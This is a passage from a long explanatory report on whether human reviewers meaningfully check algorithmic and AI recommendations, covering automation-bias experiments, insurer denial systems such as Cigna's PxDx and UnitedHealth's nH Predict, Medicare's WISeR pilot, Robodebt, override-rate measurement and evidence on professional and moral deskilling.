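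This is encouraging, but less so for families whose risk the model overstated, since workers still investigated more than half of those wrongly marked "mandatory". The study also measures errors against the score the model should have produced. It therefore shows that workers resisted a computing fault, not that they can recognise when a correctly working model has misjudged a family.

The workers apparently resisted these scores without discovering the fault. They had listened to the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history, so they could form a sound opinion whether or not they suspected the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the model existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

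### Following advice selectively

Other research on public decisions suggests that people reject some wrong advice but accept other wrong advice for bad reasons. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about them. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again regardless of its source. The researchers did not find this bias in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare-benefit scandal, which they thought might have made officials more alert to discrimination.

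*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers who judge recommendations this way will catch errors that conflict with their intuition, but they will also reject correct recommendations that conflict with their prejudices, and they are unlikely to question errors that confirm those prejudices.

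Judges in Maryland showed a related pattern when human mistakes led to incorrect sentencing recommendations, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more willing to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

### Why the results differ

The causes of automation bias are part of the explanation. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes the bias as a mental shortcut in which people follow a recommendation instead of looking for information themselves. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued from research on aviation that automated cues make people less likely to seek other evidence or think hard about the evidence they have. Complex tasks and time pressure make the shortcut more tempting. Advice from people can have the same effect. Sánchez cites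 an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

**Independent information.** A reviewer who knows something the system doesn't can reach the right answer without finding out why the output is wrong. The benefits officer is in this position once he has read the mother's note. The child-welfare workers had a phone call and a set of records, but the physicians in the drug experiments had only the AI's label until they saw each outcome, and the radiologists had to judge from the same image that the AI had supposedly analysed. A reviewer who sees only a risk score and the data behind it is closer to the radiologists' position.

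Following the AI against one's own judgement can be sensible. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, the AI classifies 96% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 86% of the time. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, it is right in only 20% of disagreements. A doctor who always defers will do well in the first case and badly in the second, and she cannot tell from a single recording which case she is in.

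She could learn something by counting how often she and the AI disagree. Disagreements would rise from about 22 in every 100 recordings to 50, and to 80 if the AI were always wrong. In the heart-sound study, the participants who judged first could in principle have noticed such a rise, but two-thirds of them did not report any decline in the AI's performance, even when the researchers asked.

On a hospital ward, counting how often the AI is right may be useless because the condition it looks for is rare. The error rates in the independent test that exposed the Epic Sepsis Model's weakness imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model would have raised an alert for 22 of those patients and missed 44. It would also have raised about 159 false alerts, which doctors could hardly overlook. But the 44 missed patients were among about 819 without an alert, so a doctor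 who assumed that no alert meant no sepsis would have been right about 95% of the time.

Feedback on outcomes helps reviewers only if they can compare those outcomes fairly. The physicians in the drug experiments saw every outcome and still misjudged the drug, partly because they left so few "highly sensitive" patients untreated. They would have needed someone to show them the recovery rates for treated and untreated patients side by side.

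**Stakes.** People examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it, according to *Computer Says No*. This may have helped the child-welfare workers, who were handling real allegations of abuse. But clinicians don't always review carefully, even when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

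A trial in working clinics found no sign of doctors copying the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes from doctors who had not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. The doctors may have thought for themselves, but they may also have ignored the chatbot or agreed with it. Unlike the laboratory studies, this comparison does not show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

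### Factual errors and moral ones

Laboratory experiments can exaggerate automation bias, because participants know that nobody will be hurt. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians, acknowledges that a web-based task can only partly capture the risk in a real decision. Experiments can also understate the bias. Participants in the heart-sound study could replay a recording as often as they liked, whereas a doctor on a busy ward has little time. Reviewers also have less reason to stay alert when errors are rare, as they are with a good system.

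More fundamentally, most of these experiments are limited to factual errors. The researchers knew whether a heartbeat was normal or a drug worked, and participants had little else to notice. In the heart-sound study, participants learned only the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording came from. In the drug experiments, they knew the AI's label and that every patient had the same invented disease. None of the patients had family circumstances, such as a wife with dementia, that participants could overlook.

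The hospital doctor has one advantage over the participants in these experiments, because her patient has told her about his wife, which is information the software doesn't have. Independent information like this helped the child-welfare workers. But the doctor also has to treat the patient's remark as a reason that could change the decision, and a test of whether she can spot a misread X-ray does not measure whether she does so.

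Mistaken overrides are as hard to count in child welfare as in medicine. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that call workers are not supposed to follow the score every time, because risk is only one consideration. A worker might reasonably close a high-scoring report because co-workers have just investigated the same family.

The teacher experiments come closer to testing a moral failure. Participants had evidence against the prediction, but gave that evidence less weight when the teacher belonged to a stereotyped minority. A benefits officer with the same habit might override fraud flags for claimants who remind him of his own family and accept them for everyone else. He would look like an independent reviewer in the agency's override statistics.

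## What happens to human review in hospitals, insurers and public agencies

Reviewers at work have to divide their day among all the cases the software sends them, unlike the participants in the heart-sound experiment. How carefully they can read each case therefore depends largely on how many reviewers their employer has hired.

### How many reviewers ten minutes takes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each needs ten minutes of a person's attention. Reviewing them all takes about 167 hours, so the organisation needs about 21 reviewers who each work eight hours without a break. If it employs only two, each case gets about 58 seconds.

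Two reviewers who insist on spending ten minutes on each case will finish 96 cases in a day and leave 904 for the next, when another 1,000 arrive. Their manager can hire more people, send fewer cases for review, let the backlog grow or let the reviews get shorter. Shorter reviews are the cheapest option, and they are the hardest for outsiders to detect because every file still carries a reviewer's name.

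Ten minutes is only an assumption. A radiologist may need a few seconds to check a spot that software has highlighted, while an insurance doctor may need half an hour for a long medical record.

### Cigna's batch denials

The American insurer Cigna built a system called PxDx, which is much simpler than modern AI but raises the same problem for reviewers. It compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. If the claim doesn't match the list, PxDx marks it for denial as medically unnecessary. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review such denials, so Cigna's medical directors signed them.

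ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, the denials would have taken 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 150 doctors over the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would have left her about ten seconds for each even if she had done nothing else.

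Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to do 50. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews never stop anyone from getting care because they happen after treatment. How many claims the doctors took out of a batch and paid is unclear, so nobody outside Cigna can calculate an override rate.

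Cigna's own figures suggest why the reviews were so short. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it went on to add it. It had previously paid for every such test without looking at the patient's file. Officials expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. But former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, ordinary reviews would have cost about $3.6 million. On these figures, adding the test saved money only if nobody reviewed the denials properly.

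Appeals could not make up for this, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

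The second Cigna doctor's letter cited van Terheyden's records, so somebody had apparently looked at them. The review failed at that stage because the doctor applied a requirement without considering whether any patient in his position could meet it.

Patients in California sued Cigna in 2023. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that a judge let some claims proceed because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides were asking for more time to question a company witness (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The case had not reached trial, so former employees' accounts had not been tested in court.

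### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In a similar lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the two sides dispute whether software makes decisions at all. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool, nH Predict, to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end their coverage.

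UnitedHealth denies that its doctors rely on nH Predict when they refuse coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot refuse it. The company says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who judge each patient by Medicare's criteria.

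The company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set the date for checking whether a patient still needs the facility. A prediction of 14 days could therefore lead to an earlier check than a prediction of 30 days, even if the doctor who later refuses coverage never sees the prediction. UnitedHealth says the coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgement.

How free coordinators are to override the algorithm is also in dispute. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a report by the news outlet STAT that managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Such a target would discourage overrides without forbidding them. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so if the target applied to every patient, coordinators would have had almost no room to disagree. If it applied to the average across patients,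 they could have kept one patient longer only by sending another home earlier.

The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the increase, because UnitedHealth handed review of these cases to naviHealth at the same time, and new staff or stricter policies could also explain it.

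The judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the people who recommended care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The order does not settle whether nH Predict decides coverage. Much of the case depends on whether UnitedHealth kept a contractual promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers say damages could include the extra amount members paid for their plans because of the alleged misconduct. Under this theory, members can be overcharged if a company promises human review and doesn't provide it, even if it never refused them care.

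The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of other members, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, is also testing AI review. In a pilot that runs from 1 January 2026 to the end of 2031, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain services in advance, such as steroid injections for back pain. The pilot covers New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that administers Medicare.

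Technology alone may not refuse a request, because a human clinician must review each refusal, according to a question-and-answer sheet republished by Warren County, New Jersey. But the clinicians work for companies that, under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, receive a share of the savings and can earn a payment when they turn a request down.

CMS added two safeguards against unjustified refusals. According to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and low quality scores reduce its pay. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS to obtain records about the pilot, found that low scores reduce pay by 5–10%. A company that increased its earnings by more than about 11% through doubtful refusals would still profit from them after the largest reduction, unless patients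 won enough appeals or CMS ended its contract.

The first months went badly. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned the pattern of denials by Virtix Health, which handles requests in Washington, and noted that some of its letters were blank or incomplete. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog, while the Arizona company blamed technical problems and said they had not affected clinical review.

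EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. These figures don't include the software's recommendations or the clinicians' changes to them, so they don't show how often clinicians disagreed with the software. A high refusal rate could mean that clinicians signed whatever the software proposed, that doctors sent in many weak requests, or that the clinicians' own judgments were strict.

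The effects on patients are also uncertain. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous", and *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says that EFF's records include reports of harm to patients. Hanson points out that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Some evidence of delay comes from a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, reported by the office of Senator Cantwell, who opposes the pilot. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The hospitals also reported refusals without clear reasons, which leave a patient's doctor with little to appeal against.

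Use of steroid injections fell by 15% and use of the other services by 19.5%, according to a research letter in *JAMA* that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch (summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary. Someone would have to examine a sample of refused cases to find out, and CMS could use the same check to learn whether the clinicians' reviews are any good.

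### Job centres, police stations and Robodebt

Public agencies have had similar problems even though they don't profit from refusals. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three groups. A person's group determined what help they could get, and those in the third could get very little. Staff were free to change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons staff gave included a lack of time and fear of their supervisors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government ended the scheme the following year.

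In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported her partner's violence will suffer more of it. Officers can raise the score if they think it is too low. The Eticas Foundation, which audited the system externally, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia, who use a risk tool called RisCanvi, changed its results in about 3% of cases.

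The Polish figure is fairly good evidence of rubber-stamping because the staff themselves explained it. The Spanish figures are harder to interpret. A police officer who has interviewed a frightened woman might agree with a high score because the interview supports it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency takes people out of the process. From 2016 the government compared the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income from the tax office. It often divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and demanded money from anyone who seemed to have earned too much while on benefits. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. The calculation would give her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income during the months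 when she earned nothing.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such differences themselves and could ask an employer when someone had worked. The scheme left recipients to disprove the calculation. This allowed the department to go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week without a proportional increase in staff. In 2019 the government conceded in court that debts based on this averaging had no proper legal basis, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

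The calculation was simple arithmetic, so a more accurate prediction model would not have fixed the problem. An officer with the student's payslips could have seen in ten minutes that she had stopped working. But checking 20,000 cases a week at ten minutes each would have required more than 80 full-time officers, and cases that required a call to an employer would have taken much longer.

### Hospitals after the launch

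Hospitals involve clinicians when they develop AI systems, but there is much less evidence that they keep doing so afterwards. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026), Yesil summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had consulted clinicians during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

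The finding does not fully support Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live. A hospital may have a monitoring committee that the researchers did not mention, and doctors may still check individual outputs informally. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a broader synthesis of published reviews, concludes more cautiously that such governance exists, but that hospitals carry it out unevenly and there is little evidence from routine care of how well it works.

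Doctors on the wards did not recognise the Epic Sepsis Model's failures, and individual reviewers will miss similar ones unless someone combines their observations.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

A reviewer who rarely disagrees with an AI system may be careless, or the system may rarely be wrong. Suppose a fraud model gives a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 files and gets 20 wrong. Three officers each review all of them:

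| Officer | Overrides | Model's errors corrected | New errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and judges it correctly | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Overrides 20 files at random | 20 | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two officers both have an override rate of 2%, but the first removes every error while the second almost doubles their number. The third reviews nothing, yet leaves fewer errors than the second. A manager who demanded more overrides would encourage officers to act like the second, while punishing overrides would encourage them to act like the third.

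The override rate is more informative when combined with other information about the cases, such as how often the model is wrong. If an audit finds that the model is wrong in 20% of files and officers override 1%, they must be missing at least 19 of every 20 errors. A similar audit in Poland could have shown whether staff were right to leave so many results unchanged.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals track override rates alongside procedure times, further tests, patients' outcomes and results for different groups of patients. For a benefits office, several other measures would help to separate real agreement from rubber-stamping:

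- **Time in the file.** Officers who spend 40 seconds on a two-page form and 40 seconds on a 60-page file are probably not reading the longer one. Time can rule out a real review, as it seems to in Cigna's case, but a long time doesn't prove that one took place.
- **Fresh decisions.** A second officer judges a random sample of files without seeing the model's answer. If the first officer agrees with the model far more often than the second does, the model is probably influencing the first. The comparison doesn't establish which of them is right.
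- **Planted errors.** The agency mixes fictional files with wrong recommendations into the normal workload and counts how many the officers catch. It needs fictional files with correct recommendations too, or an officer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.
- **Successful appeals.** If many claimants win, the officers are missing errors. If few appeal, as Cigna expected of its patients, the agency learns very little.

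The timing of these tests also matters. Spatola reports that in his own research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the system went wrong. An agency that tests its officers only in their first week may get a result that no longer holds a year later. He also argues that deferring to a system can be rational for staff whose employer rewards speed, because they lose more than they gain by questioning it. Planted errors could reveal this deference, but training would not fix it if the speed targets stayed the same.

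### Where review has worked

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already has something close to a blind test, because it hides its model's flags from the officers who check requests for advance payments. Its reported results imply that officers refuse flagged requests about three times as often as randomly chosen ones. Since the officers cannot be copying the hidden flags, they must be responding to something in the files.

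That is better evidence of independent judgement than an override rate. It doesn't prove the refusals are correct, since the officers and the model might have the same biases about some kinds of claimant. But the department retrained the model because officers disagreed with its output for some age groups, so their reviews helped to correct the system as well as individual decisions.

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County also caught many wrong scores, and the outside doctor in van Terheyden's case corrected a refusal that two of Cigna's own doctors had signed. In each of these examples, reviewers had information beyond the software's output. The child-welfare workers saw the score, so reviewers can judge independently even when the recommendation isn't hidden from them. The outside doctor didn't work for Cigna, but few organisations would pay for an outside reviewer for every case.

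Testing whether review works takes much less staff time than reviewing every file well. If a model is wrong in 2% of files, an auditor who rechecks 1,000 files will find about 20 errors and can see how many the reviewers caught. At ten minutes per file, the audit takes 167 hours, or about a month's work for one person. An agency that handles 1,000 files a day would need 21 reviewers to spend that long on each file. If it can afford only two, it could still run the audit to find out what they are missing.

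## Does relying on AI wear away skill and moral judgement?

Reviewers may catch fewer errors after several years of working with AI than an audit shows them catching this year. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. If they are right, human review becomes harder to justify over time, because it depends on reviewers who can correct the software's mistakes.

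Warnings about deskilling, the loss of a professional ability through disuse, combine three claims. A doctor may lose technical skill and find fewer growths without help. She may also lose moral perception, so that she no longer notices when a remark about a wife at home matters to the decision. Finally, her values may drift towards whatever the system rewards. Researchers have measured technical skill in working hospitals, with conflicting results. The claim about moral perception rests almost entirely on argument. Experiments show that AI can change moral choices within a single session, but not that it changes anyone's values permanently.

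### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

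Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less focused without them.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed in ways the records missed. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which tends to happen when a rate has been unusually high by chance. Much of the fall came from the five women doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's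 rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

When using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still a smaller share than before AI was introduced. Either their own skill had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and add that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group have already lost skill from using it.

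A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

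| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. A modest loss is still possible, since the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to roughly 23%. The inexperienced doctors' last stage came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

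Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), makes that explanation less convincing. It followed a single centre for three years while half of its examination units had AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. Three years of practice could have offset some loss of skill, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large loss.

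In an October 2026 review, Sánchez identified only the Polish study as direct evidence and called its finding a "signal" that needs confirmation. The Norwegian and Japanese results weaken that signal, at least as evidence of lasting harm to experienced doctors.

Even a real decline might not be bad overall. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention from scanning each image to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths they found. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

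*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a similar reassurance from the surgeon Nabil Chehade. He once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Now, 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Losing a skill does little harm if the technology can also handle the cases that used to require it. An X-ray system may eventually meet that condition for diagnosis, but a system with no information about a patient's wife cannot replace a doctor who asks about her.

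### Learning with AI

Beginners, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 168 people worked on reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with AI. The researchers then took the AI away. On the last three problems, people who had used it skipped more and solved 76% on average, compared with 89% for the others.

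Programmers showed a similar pattern. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* reports that the AI company Anthropic randomly assigned 52 software engineers to do a coding task with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 50% on a later quiz about the material, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

Such results depend partly on the kind of help people get. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which unrestricted AI helped high-school pupils while they practised mathematics but left them worse at it on their own. A tutor that gave structured help largely avoided the harm. These experiments do not establish durable skill loss, according to the same paper. Qazinform mentions more direct evidence from accountants who had relied on automated software for over a decade. When they lost access, many had forgotten how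 to do routine tasks.

Training with AI may even produce better doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI and three who learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI assistance, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts during training taught a habit of careful inspection. But earlier research found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so the whole difference could be due to the three AI-trained doctors being naturally more talented.

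### Moral skill and practice

The ethicist Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) that people need moral skills before they can develop practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act on it. Practical wisdom takes practice, so people lose the means of acquiring it when technology removes occasions for judgement. Vallor thought that technology could also build moral skills, but that market and cultural forces were not pushing it in that direction.

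On this argument, the hospital doctor is at less risk than her junior colleagues. If she has spent 20 years asking patients who is at home with them, she may keep asking whatever her screen shows. A junior doctor who has always started from a recommendation may never form the habit. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised a similar question about child-welfare workers the county would hire after introducing its risk model. If so, the damage might appear only when experienced staff retire, long after any pilot has ended.

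*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) proposes a faster mechanism, a "loss of ethical sensitivity" that comes from seeing a case mainly through the tool. People also become less likely to notice that the model needs changing. This could be only a problem of attention, which might disappear when the tool is switched off, but a doctor who had never learned to notice ethical problems would still miss them.

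There is little data on either mechanism. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. Researchers could get better evidence by copying the Norwegian design. Benefits officers would judge, without AI, pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's explanation. They would do this before their agency introduces a fraud model, while they are using the model on other files, and after the agency removes it. Suppose they respond to the claimant's explanation in 80 of 100 pairs before the model is introduced and in 65 during its use. If the number returned to 80 soon after the model was removed, the problem would probably have been attention. If it stayed at 65, Vallor's account would look stronger.

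Her argument also assumes that working without AI gives people good practice in moral judgement, and often it doesn't. An officer who has seven minutes per file and rarely learns what happened to the people he refused may mostly be practising how to decide quickly. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals when they screened applications without AI.

Some writers hope that people will gain moral skill as they lose technical skill. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that attention to judgement and character could turn deskilling into "re-skilling". It also says there is no sure way to stop people from always handing the same task to AI and losing that narrow skill. Staff could also practise moral judgement separately from their casework. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*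 (2025) describes structured discussions of concrete AI scenarios, modelled on how early monastic communities made decisions. The researchers have tried these discussions in three pilot studies.

### Delegating dishonesty and taking moral advice

Controlled experiments have tested how AI affects moral choices, though mostly with members of the public. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three-quarters were when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. The share fell to 12–16% when they could only set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them benefit from lying without having to ask for a lie.

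These participants were playing for small sums, with no patient or claimant to harm and no professional licence to lose. They also gave instructions to a machine, whereas a benefits officer receives recommendations from one. They were more like a manager who tells a fraud team to maximise savings and leaves the model to determine whose payments stop. Even in that case, the experiment shows that delegation makes dishonesty easier, but not that it makes people less honest afterwards.

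Advice from AI can also change moral judgements. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Before answering, participants read a statement from ChatGPT that argued for or against the sacrifice. Their judgements tended to follow the statement, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

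That last figure matters for professionals, because a doctor who doesn't know what influenced her decision cannot fully answer for it. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, the chatbot is now old, and a doctor who has faced many end-of-life decisions may be harder to sway than someone considering a dilemma for the first time. To show that values drift, researchers would have to follow the same professionals for months or years.

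### How medicine's own standards may change

Values can also shift across a whole profession. Ranisch and Salloch consider how AI agents might change the duties doctors and patients have to each other. They speculate, based on past changes and on how medical AI already affects practice.

AI can create new obligations for doctors. If it becomes clearly better at diagnosis, patients and courts may come to regard a doctor who doesn't use it as negligent. A doctor who does use it may have to explain and vouch for outputs she doesn't fully understand. Patients used to a chatbot that is always available and sounds confident may expect the same of her, which would make it harder for her to admit uncertainty.

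People may also value a task less once a machine does it. If an AI agent asks every patient about life at home, a hospital could start to treat that conversation as routine data collection and give nurses less time for it. Ranisch and Salloch similarly worry that people will come to see empathy as a technical performance.

Ranisch and Salloch do not regard every such change as a loss. In the second half of the twentieth century, respect for patients' autonomy replaced much of the paternalism that doctors had considered proper. They suggest that one way to judge future changes is to ask whether they serve medicine's purpose of promoting and restoring health. Useful reforms would pass that test, but so could a discharge system that cures the man's pneumonia without accounting for what happens to his wife.

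### Time to listen and evidence of bias

The most common counterargument is that AI will give professionals more time for people. *Ontological deskilling* notes that advocates expect automation of repetitive work to free doctors for complex reasoning and patient care. Ranisch and Salloch also expect new work, because overseeing a network of AI agents may resemble supervising a team of junior colleagues. Employers decide what happens to any time saved. A benefits officer whose easy files go to AI has more time for the difficult ones only if his manager doesn't send him more files.

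AI projects can also expose inconsistency in human decisions, as Amsterdam's did when the city tested its caseworkers alongside the model. An agency could use such results to show officers which claimants they treat differently. Officers rarely get this feedback from ordinary casework.

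## Who is blamed and who is liable

A doctor who has lost some of her skill at checking AI still signs the decision, and patients and courts will probably hold her responsible first if it goes wrong. Whether that is fair depends on how much control she had.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create responsibility gaps. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and influence its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning in use follows rules that its makers didn't write and its operators can't see, so neither group has enough control to be responsible.

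The moral crumple zone, an idea from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, looks like the opposite problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

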